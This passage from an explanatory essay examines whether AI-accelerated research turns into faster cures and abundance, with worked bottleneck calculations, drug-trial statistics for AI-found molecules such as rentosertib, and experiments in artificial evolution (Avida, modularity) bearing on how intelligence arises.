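overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is 0.5, so the project speeds up as follows:

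| Speed of coding | Time for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 15 weeks | 1.33 |
| 10 times as fast | 11 weeks | 1.82 |
| 100 times as fast | 10.1 weeks | 1.98 |
| Instant | 10 weeks | 2 |

If coding takes 10 weeks of a 20-week project, even instant coding only doubles the pace, because the other 10 weeks remain. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast at coding saves less than a week. Once coding is 10 times as fast, halving the 6 weeks of experiments would save more time than any further improvement in coding.

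METR's factor of two, by contrast, measures overall progress on benchmarks, so it already includes the effect of slow stages. In the example, coding would have to become 19 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.9. If real AI research is anything like this, AI is probably also helping with other stages, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, or coding was more than half of the work to begin with.

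Researchers can also raise the cap by starting a second project while the experiments for the first are running, or by choosing projects that need more code and fewer experiments. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning to analyse Anthropic's coding figures. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase code output only up to a limit, so a larger increase would suggest that the bottleneck is not strict. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

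Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. That is a reason to expect AI development to speed up further, at least for a while. It does not apply to sciences in which people have to grow cells or wait for patients to respond, most importantly drug development.

### How creative the results are

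Some of the advocates' own colleagues doubt that AI has yet shown the kind of creativity that open-ended search is meant to produce. In the profile of Stanley's team at Lila Sciences, the researcher Thomas Sheppard says that AI has shown some "incremental or derivative creativity", which can be helpful, but he thinks "true transformative creativity" probably needs another breakthrough. Lu and colleagues are similarly unsure whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. They found that the AI Scientist had proposed an idea that a human team later developed independently and published, though the human team carried it out better.

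Lehman, who works with Sheppard, is more optimistic. He sees no necessary obstacle to algorithms being prolifically creative and, like Clune in 2019, points to evolution as an example, though evolution doesn't show how much computation algorithms would need. Clune expects progress to come from communities of AI scientists that build on one another's discoveries. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he says this could lead to endless discovery and the next major scientific revolution. The group-evolving coding agents lend his view a little support, since they did better when they shared discoveries, but they were all working towards higher scores on fixed tests.

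Sheppard spoke before OpenAI's October release and the DeepMind papers. The DeepMind proof is hard to call merely incremental, because it combined a new way of writing the problem with tools that number theorists rarely use for such questions. It is also evidence that this kind of creativity does not require a search without a goal, since the agents had an exact target that two mathematicians had set 42 years earlier. But the agents did not think of the question themselves, and the open-ended systems that are supposed to invent their own questions have not yet produced anything comparable.

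## Do faster discoveries become cures and abundance?

AI can already take years off the search for a new drug, but the trials that follow take much longer, and there is little sign that AI has shortened them. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The strongest medical results so far come from ordinary machine learning rather than open-ended search.

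### From a target to an approved drug

Most new drugs begin with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that seems to help cause a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, and refine it until they have a candidate worth testing. Researchers test the candidate in cells and animals, then in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III repeats that test in a larger group. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

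| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | Left of every 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 3 to 5 years | rarely published | – |
| Tests in cells and animals | about 1 year | rarely published | 100 |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | 52 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | 15 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | 9 |
| Application and review | 1.3 years | 91% | 8 |

The figures for the last four stages are averages from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the American trade group BIO and its partners. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the estimate for finding a candidate. Cancer drugs do worse than most. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million (including the cost of failures) for the three phases, and a less than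 5% chance of getting through all of them.

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the whole path at 12 to 15 years, slightly less than the table suggests. It also shows that official review is no longer the main delay. The FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, while trials have lengthened from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

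### Five years of discovery cut to one

Suppose AI reduces the time needed to find a candidate from five years to one, and nothing else changes. Using the times in the table, the path to approval was

5 + 1 + 2.3 + 3.6 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 16.5 years,

and is now

1 + 1 + 2.3 + 3.6 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 12.5 years.

If discovery took one year instead of five, patients would get the drug four years sooner. The whole path from discovery to patient would be only 1.3 times as fast, and instant discovery would save just one more year. Still, for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, getting the drug four years sooner could save 400,000 lives.

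The saving is larger if the first attempts fail. Suppose two candidates in a row fail in Phase II, researchers learn something from each failure, and the third succeeds. If discovery takes five years per candidate, each failure takes 11.9 years and the cure arrives after about 40. Cutting discovery to one year reduces the total to about 28. Companies usually try several candidates at once, so the real saving would often be smaller, but faster discovery could help most with diseases for which many drugs have already failed.

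Cheaper discovery also lets a company start more projects. But each promising candidate still needs its own trials, so if there were many more candidates, there would soon be too little money and too few hospitals and patients to test them all.

### Rentosertib

The most advanced test of whether faster discoveries become cures is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI program to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy people found no serious safety problem.

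In the Phase II trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (interval −116.1 to 75.6). Doctors generally consider a change of about 80 mL large enough to matter to a patient.

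This is promising but far from conclusive. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference between the groups of 119 mL, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 248, so the drug might have had no effect on breathing. Insilico also highlights the best of three dosing schedules, which makes a chance result more likely.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist not involved in the trial, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that he would also want to know why rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, two established treatments. Both will soon be cheaper as their patents expire, so a new drug that adds nothing to them would struggle to sell. Insilico, however, says that patients on the highest dose in the trial improved on average whether or not they took the older drugs. About half the patients took them, which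 leaves roughly nine people in each group, too few to settle the matter.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a conventional trial in which 320 patients at about 50 sites will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The company hopes to enrol the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

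That would be almost eleven years after the company identified the target at the end of 2019. AI probably cut one and a half to three and a half years from the time it usually takes to find a candidate. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, said that after that point "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Enrolling patients will take 26 months, more than twice as long as each patient will spend on the drug.

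The time saved may understate the benefit of AI. Researchers had studied TNIK mainly as a cancer target, and rentosertib is the first drug to target it in fibrosis. If the drug works and nobody else would have tried targeting TNIK in fibrosis for a decade, AI deserves credit for ten years of treatment. Cruwys was cautiously optimistic about the target, but pointed out that Insilico had mined the same kinds of data and used the same animal models as the rest of the industry.

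Rentosertib did not come from open-ended search. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* explains that Insilico combined a generative adversarial network with reinforcement learning. In such a network, one part generates molecules and another classifies them as real or generated. Reinforcement learning then steers the generation towards molecules that score highly. Insilico's program searched through many molecules, but only for one that met requirements people had set in advance.

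### How AI-found drugs do in trials

One drug can succeed or fail by chance, so the record of the whole group matters more. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the first industry-wide analysis in 2024. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-found molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, a rate of 88%, compared with 40% to 65% for the industry. In Phase II the rate for AI-found molecules fell to about 40%.

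BCG called the 40% success rate about average, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook put the current industry average at 29%. The sample is too small to show whether 40% is better than average. BioSpace mentions only ten completed trials, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The Phase I result is firmer, since 21 successes in 24 suggests a true rate of at least 68%.

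*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the drop. Phase I results depend mostly on the molecule's properties, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase II results depend on whether the drug acts on the right target for the disease. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* give a less flattering explanation for the good Phase I results, arguing that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common anyway.

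BCG estimated that AI would raise a molecule's chance of passing all the phases from 5–10% to 9–18%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans*. No AI-found drug in the analysis had finished Phase III, so BCG assumed the usual success rate there. Calculations from the table of stages give a similar result. Raising the Phase I success rate alone from 52% to 88% would increase approvals from 8 to 13 of every 100 candidates. Doubling the Phase II rate instead would increase them to 16. Either change would give patients more drugs, but wouldn't shorten the wait for each one.

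Some AI drug programmes have also disappointed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals' drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, and that Exscientia abandoned a programme after a competitor's results suggested it would not work. IntuitionLabs notes that Schrödinger stopped developing another drug in August 2025 after it killed two patients. Most drugs fail, so these cases don't show that AI does worse than people.

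The first approval may go to Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib rather than rentosertib. Zasocitinib beat a rival in a late-stage trial, according to Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). IntuitionLabs calls the drug AI-associated. Whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on how much computer help that label requires, and the same uncertainty affects every success rate above.

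### Proteins and mammograms

Newer models can help with the first stage even without special training in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which designs to test. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports that about 11% of the designs bound.

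An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an 11% chance, testing 26 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. But a protein that binds to its target may not change the course of the disease, or the immune system may attack it. The result could shorten the three to five years it takes to find a candidate, but it doesn't change the later stages.

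A Swedish trial of breast screening provides much stronger evidence of a benefit to patients. Gommers and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the medical site ecancer.

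Finding more cancers is valuable only if it leads to better treatment. Cancers diagnosed between screenings tend to be more dangerous, so a drop in their number would be one sign of this. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial has not shown that fewer women die. The first women enrolled in 2021 and the full results appeared in January 2026, so even a program that only reads images can need about five years of testing.

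Neither the protein designs nor the mammography program used open-ended search. GPT-6.2 designed proteins for five targets that people had chosen, and the screening program had learned to recognise cancer from labelled images. BCG grouped drugs by the kind of company that found them, not by search method, so we can't tell from its figures whether open-ended methods do better. Lila Sciences' search for mRNA drugs would be a more direct test if one of those drugs reached patients.

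### Could superintelligence shorten the trials?

Advocates respond to the four-year calculation by arguing that a superintelligence would speed up the slow stages too. Amodei first made this argument in full in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and predicts that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

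Amodei reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are general tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more intelligence could produce them at least ten times as fast, because the same few people often make them and because many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The AI he envisions would plan and direct experiments as well as analyse other people's data.

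He then turns to trials. They are slow, he argues, largely because most drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 16σ² / d²,

where d is the average benefit and σ is how much patients vary. The confidence intervals from the rentosertib trial suggest a σ of about 200 mL. The numbers are then as follows:

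| Average benefit of the drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40 mL | 400 |
| 80 mL | 100 |
| 160 mL | 25 |

Amodei is right that much better drugs would get through trials much faster, because a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many patients. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients in 26 months. At that rate, it could enrol 50 in about four months, and a 52-week trial would take around 17 months from the first patient to the results, instead of the 39 that Insilico expects.

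The formula covers only whether the drug works. Regulators also want to know about rare harms, and a large benefit doesn't make those easier to find. If none of the patients who take a drug has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of patients. A trial that gives the drug to 25 people could miss a side effect that affects one person in ten. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people. Patients and regulators may accept that uncertainty for a fatal disease with no treatment, but they are unlikely to accept it for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

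Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months by his count, as an example of what is possible. Their trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and enough people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so a prevention trial has to wait for some of the untreated patients to decline, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts who will. Amodei hopes AI will find such signs, particularly for ageing, and will build laboratory models that predict what a drug does in people.

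Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei confuses the quality of a drug with the speed of a trial. A better drug is more likely to pass, but somebody still has to recruit patients and run the study. However, the table above shows that quality also affects speed, because a very good drug needs fewer patients. The article's other objection is harder to answer. It argues that AI needs detailed data from people to design good drugs, especially data from small early trials, and that slow trials limit the supply. If so, more intelligence cannot fully make up for slow trials.

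Amodei accepts many of these limits, including that cells and animals grow at their own pace and that some experiments have to follow others. He is very sceptical that anyone could get a century of progress in one year. He expects a delay of at least about a year for each drug, with many in development at once. The disagreement is mainly about how far the delay can fall from the current ten-plus years.

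OpenAI's paper on the life sciences is more modest about the near future. It calls trials the real bottleneck and cites an estimate that AI could shorten them by more than 20% by finding suitable patients, improving trial design and spotting failing treatments early. Rentosertib's 26 months of enrolment suggest that finding patients faster would help. In the worked example, a 20% cut saves 1.8 years. Combined with one-year discovery, it shortens the path from 16.5 years to 10.7. OpenAI sells AI to researchers and so has a reason to be optimistic, but with the 20% cut it cites, patients would still wait more than a decade.

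The same paper contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold after inflation, even though chemists became able to make compounds 800 times as fast and DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. Like Socher, OpenAI blames the splitting of science into specialties, and it expects AI trained on all of them to restore the links. That may be right, but AI would have to make drug research more productive, which several earlier revolutions in technology did not do.

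Some treatments can skip much of the usual development process. In 2025, a team developed a gene-editing therapy for a single baby in six months. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for a different disease, since its basic safety is already known. OpenAI describes a patient with a severe wheat allergy who stopped reacting after taking dupilumab for eczema. Before anything about the case had been published, a researcher gave the details to GPT-5 Pro, which ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. Finding new uses for approved drugs could help people soon, but the OpenAI case is a company's anecdote about its own product, and most diseases have no suitable existing drug.

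So far, the Phase II results do not clearly show that AI finds drugs with unusually large effects, as Amodei's argument requires. They are a poor guide to superintelligence, because the drugs tested came from programs much weaker than today's. They do show that getting better at chemistry is not enough. AI also has to understand disease well enough to choose the right targets, and no one will know whether it does until patients take the drugs.

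### Abundance, education and the environment

Claims of abundance are harder to check than claims of cures, because they have no equivalent of a drug trial. Amodei offers the most specific version, a "dream scenario" in which developing countries' economies grow 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 20% annual growth, and ignoring population growth, the African figure would reach about $12,400 in ten years and today's American level in twenty.

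The best precedent is several East Asian economies, which grew half as fast, by about 10% a year, in the late twentieth century. At that rate, $2,000 grows to $5,200 in ten years and reaches the American level in 38. Those countries also needed factories, ports and competent governments. Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because intelligence may not solve corruption and weak institutions the way it solves technical problems.

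Even in education, which looks like the easiest promise to keep because a chatbot can already explain almost any school subject at very little cost, students can use AI without learning much. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 raised their scores on math practice problems by 48%, but when they then took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students without AI. Today's models are far more capable and might teach better, but the experiment still shows that access to a tutor doesn't guarantee learning.

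The environmental harms are arriving before the benefits. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That would be only around 3% of the world's electricity, and a better battery or a cheaper way to remove carbon from the air could make up for it many times over. Clune expects inventions of that kind. However, people would have to build them on a huge scale, and slow grid connections are already delaying data centres.

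### Who would get the benefits

Amodei argues that medical inventions have an unusually good record of reaching people. He guesses that about half of the health benefits from powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. There are precedents for this. Vaccination campaigns eliminated smallpox worldwide, and mobile phones spread through Africa without charity. He also points out that some inventions are much easier to distribute than others. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, would be simpler to deliver than a treatment that patients need every time they fall ill.

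Hepatitis C is a less encouraging case. Since about 2014, doctors have had pills that cure almost everyone within a few months. By the end of 2022, only about 20% of infected people had received the treatment, according to the World Health Organization's *Global hepatitis report 2024*. One reason was price, since the first pills were extremely expensive. Another was that only 36% of infected people had been diagnosed.

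This changes the estimated benefit of earlier cures. In the worked example, a drug that arrives four years early saves 400,000 lives if every patient gets it, but 80,000 if only a fifth do during those years. Getting an existing cure to the other four fifths, which doesn't require superintelligence, would then do far more good than finding the next one slightly sooner.

Clune recognises the problem when he calls for a rethink of resource allocation, but he doesn't say how a new system should work or who would bring it about. The technology won't create one by itself. Creating one could even become harder if AI takes over much of the work that people now do for wages, because most people use wages to pay for medicine, food and schooling, directly or through taxes.

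Without that change, there could still be major cures and great wealth, but they would go first to people and countries that can already pay. Prices would fall over time, and some benefits would spread as mobile phones did. Many of the people Clune describes, who lack clean water, healthy food or a school, would face the dangers of superintelligence from the start but wait much longer for the benefits, and some would die before the benefits reached them.

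## What artificial evolution has taught about the origins of intelligence

Artificial evolution has shown biologists how complex features can grow out of simple ones, and it has tested some explanations of how brains are organised. No run has yet gone from simple beginnings to general intelligence, so the knowledge that Clune promised from AI-GAs is still mostly a hope. That promise covers three separate questions:

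- Which conditions are enough for intelligence to arise?
- How likely is it to arise under those conditions?
- How did human intelligence arise?

Experiments with programs can bear on all three, but explaining human intelligence also takes evidence from fossils, genes and living brains.

### Only one case in nature

John Maynard Smith complained that biologists have only one evolving system to study. This limits what they can conclude, because a generalisation needs several independent cases and all known life descends from a common ancestor. A feature that every living thing shares may be necessary for life, or it may be an accident that every species inherited. Comparing more species can't show which, but studying life with a separate origin could.

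General intelligence poses the same problem, since only one lineage has ever developed science. But the artificial systems that Maynard Smith wanted to study instead are not fully independent cases, because their builders borrow heavily from what they know about life on Earth.

### Complex features in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested Darwin's idea that complex organs such as the eye evolve from simpler ones, which may have had other uses. The experiment ran in Avida, a computer world of short programs that copy themselves. Each program, or digital organism, is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Copying errors can change, add or delete an instruction. The organisms compete for processing time, which serves as their energy, and for space, because each newborn replaces a neighbour or its parent.

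Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor program. Of its 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. The ancestor could not perform any logic functions, but its descendants gained energy by evolving the ability to perform any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers and writes 1 wherever their digits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001.

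The only logic instruction was NAND, which writes 0 where both digits are 1 and 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs. Performing a function that takes at least n NANDs multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32.

Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
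|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36 cases, so it did not depend on any particular simpler function or pair of functions. EQU never evolved in the 50 populations where none of the simpler functions was rewarded, even though those populations tried more genomes (21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so a search without intermediate rewards was unlikely to succeed. With only 50 populations, the true success rate could still be up to about 6%.

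Because the computer stored every ancestor, the team could trace whole lines of descent. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Eighteen of those steps had reduced the organism's fitness. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first organism with EQU, it lost EQU. They found the same pattern in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

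Lenski and colleagues showed that the organism needed the harmful change. This is stronger evidence for stepping stones than Zhang and colleagues' finding that the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agent had low-scoring ancestors.

The Avida experiment studied the evolution of EQU in the way Clune wants to study the evolution of intelligence. It found conditions under which EQU can evolve, removed some to see whether they were necessary, and counted how often it evolved. But EQU is a single logic operation, and the organisms that perform it don't learn or perceive anything.

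The experiment also started with an organism that could already reproduce. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) describes how Christoph Adami and Thomas LaBar studied the earlier step, the origin of self-replication, by generating billions of random Avida programs and checking whether each could copy itself. This directly measures how likely self-replication is to arise, at least in Avida.

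### Why brains have modules

Animal brains are modular, meaning their neurons form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. A modular network is easier to adapt, because a change to one part does less damage to the rest. But this advantage comes only in the long run, so it may be too weak to explain why modules evolved. The leading explanation was that environments keep changing in ways that recombine the same smaller problems.

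In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a different explanation for modularity, that connections take resources to build and run. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel input, four pixels on the left and four on the right, contained an object, defined as one of a set of chosen patterns. Selection favoured accuracy alone in 50 runs, and both accuracy and less wiring in another 50.

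After 25,000 generations, the networks with a wiring cost had a typical modularity score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those without one. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a wiring cost and in none of the runs without one. The typical network with a wiring cost also solved the task perfectly, while the typical network without one got 98% of the answers right.

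The researchers then took networks with perfect scores and changed the task so that an object in either half was enough. Networks that had evolved with a penalty for wiring typically adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65. When the tasks were reversed, the figures were 12 and 222.5 generations.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* that a connection cost also leads networks to evolve hierarchy, with larger modules made up of smaller ones. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

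These studies come closest to explaining something about human brains, because evidence from real animals supports their assumption. Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that evolution has kept the total length of wiring in nervous systems low. The simulation shows that pressure to limit wiring can produce modules, but not how much of the brain's modularity came from it. The researchers expect that several causes contributed. Modularity is also only one feature of intelligent brains, and the simulated networks, which recognise eight-pixel patterns, are not intelligent.

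### Replaying the tape

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if someone could rewind life's history and let it run again. He thought human-level intelligence would probably not return. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, reviewed evidence from isolated places such as Australia, from species that evolved the same feature separately, and from laboratory experiments, but found no straightforward answer.

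Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, describes evolution as a mixture of adaptation, chance and history. Researchers can use computers to separate their effects. In one experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues cite, researchers copied digital populations that had adapted to one environment and moved the copies to new environments. The copies adapted quickly, but their history still affected how fit they became, especially when the new environment resembled the old one.

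The 50 Avida populations that could earn all nine rewards were also replays, because they differed only in their random numbers. About half evolved EQU. The successful populations took from 51 to 721 steps to reach it, and their first organisms with EQU needed between 17 and 43 instructions to perform it. The function was therefore much more repeatable than the route to it or the program behind it. If intelligence is similar, something as clever as humans could evolve again, contrary to Gould's view, even if he was right that humans themselves would not.

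Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a while and then splitting it into copies with different random numbers. Suppose few copies made on the tenth day develop some ability, but nearly all copies made on the twentieth day do. Something between those days must have made the ability likely, and researchers could repeat the split on the intervening days to find it.

### The designer's choices

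A critic may object that a simulation can show only what its designer's choices allow. In Avida, people wrote the ancestral program, chose the available instructions and set the rewards. Clune and colleagues chose a visual task that divides into left and right parts. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes their network as the controller of a conceptual creature, which has no physical body.

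Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on the way to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their experiment showed what happens without them. Clune and colleagues can give a similar answer. The wiring cost still increased modularity, though by less, when they tried a task that needs information from all eight pixels at once.

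Varying the choices is a good reply when the claim is that something can happen, but a weaker one when the claim is about how likely it is. The 46% success rate applies only to Avida with those particular rewards. Different rewards would give a different rate, and nobody knows which ones best match the history of life. A from-scratch AI-GA would have the same problem. If it produced intelligence in half its runs, we could infer little about the odds on other planets unless its virtual worlds resembled them in the ways that affect whether intelligence evolves.

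### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune calls evolution an "existence proof" for AI-GAs, and says they are the only approach people can be certain can work, because evolution has already produced intelligence. But researchers may lack the resources to repeat the process, and it may rarely succeed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the cost of rerunning the evolution of nervous systems. They estimated that living insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. To fit a billion years into one, a computer would need

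10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. They noted that ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years. AI hardware has improved faster since then but is still many orders of magnitude short.

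Engineers could save much of this computation because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A programmer can reward intelligence directly and set gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

These shortcuts make an AI-GA more practical but less informative about how intelligence arises without help, because nobody arranged a graded series of tests for natural evolution.

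The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth also reveals less about the odds than it seems to. Suppose that intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life or one in a million. In both cases, everybody who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. How to correct for it depends on which of two rules is right:

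- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. All of those beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the discovery doesn't change the odds between the two possibilities.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's own existence favours possibilities with more observers. One in ten is 100,000 times as many planets as one in a million, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before.

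The second rule would preserve the claim that intelligence evolves easily, but it has a serious drawback. Anyone who thought there was even a small chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that it does. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use.

Intelligence that evolved outside the human lineage is better evidence of how hard it is to evolve, because people were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors however unlikely it was. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and both lineages went on to evolve memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is therefore probably not extremely hard. However, the first nervous systems may have required extraordinary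 luck, and so may the step from a crow's intelligence to a scientist's.

Artificial evolution has an advantage over Earth's history as evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because the researcher exists whether or not a run succeeds. Lenski and colleagues could count the 27 populations that never evolved the logic function EQU, but nobody can make a similar count of planets where intelligence failed to evolve. The advantage disappears if researchers keep adjusting a virtual world until something interesting happens and report only that version.

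### The dispute over hard steps

The timing of evolution on Earth is another clue to how likely intelligence is to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He knew of no reason why evolution and the life of a star should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should have found themselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that Earth is one of the rare exceptions. He proposed that intelligence requires a few "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

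Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Hardly anyone opens all five in time. The few who do spend about equally long on each of the three hardest locks, because anyone who spent hours on one of them would have run out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

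Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through a lucky planet's history. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of the last of n steps as

n × L / (n + 1),

where L is how long the planet stays habitable. More recent estimates put L for Earth at only 5 or 6 billion years. If humans appeared 80% of the way through, the best fit is four hard steps.

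Watson adds that some steps had slow consequences. Bacteria that release oxygen evolved hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex life had to wait for it. If D is the total of such delays, the formula becomes

(n × L + D) / (n + 1).

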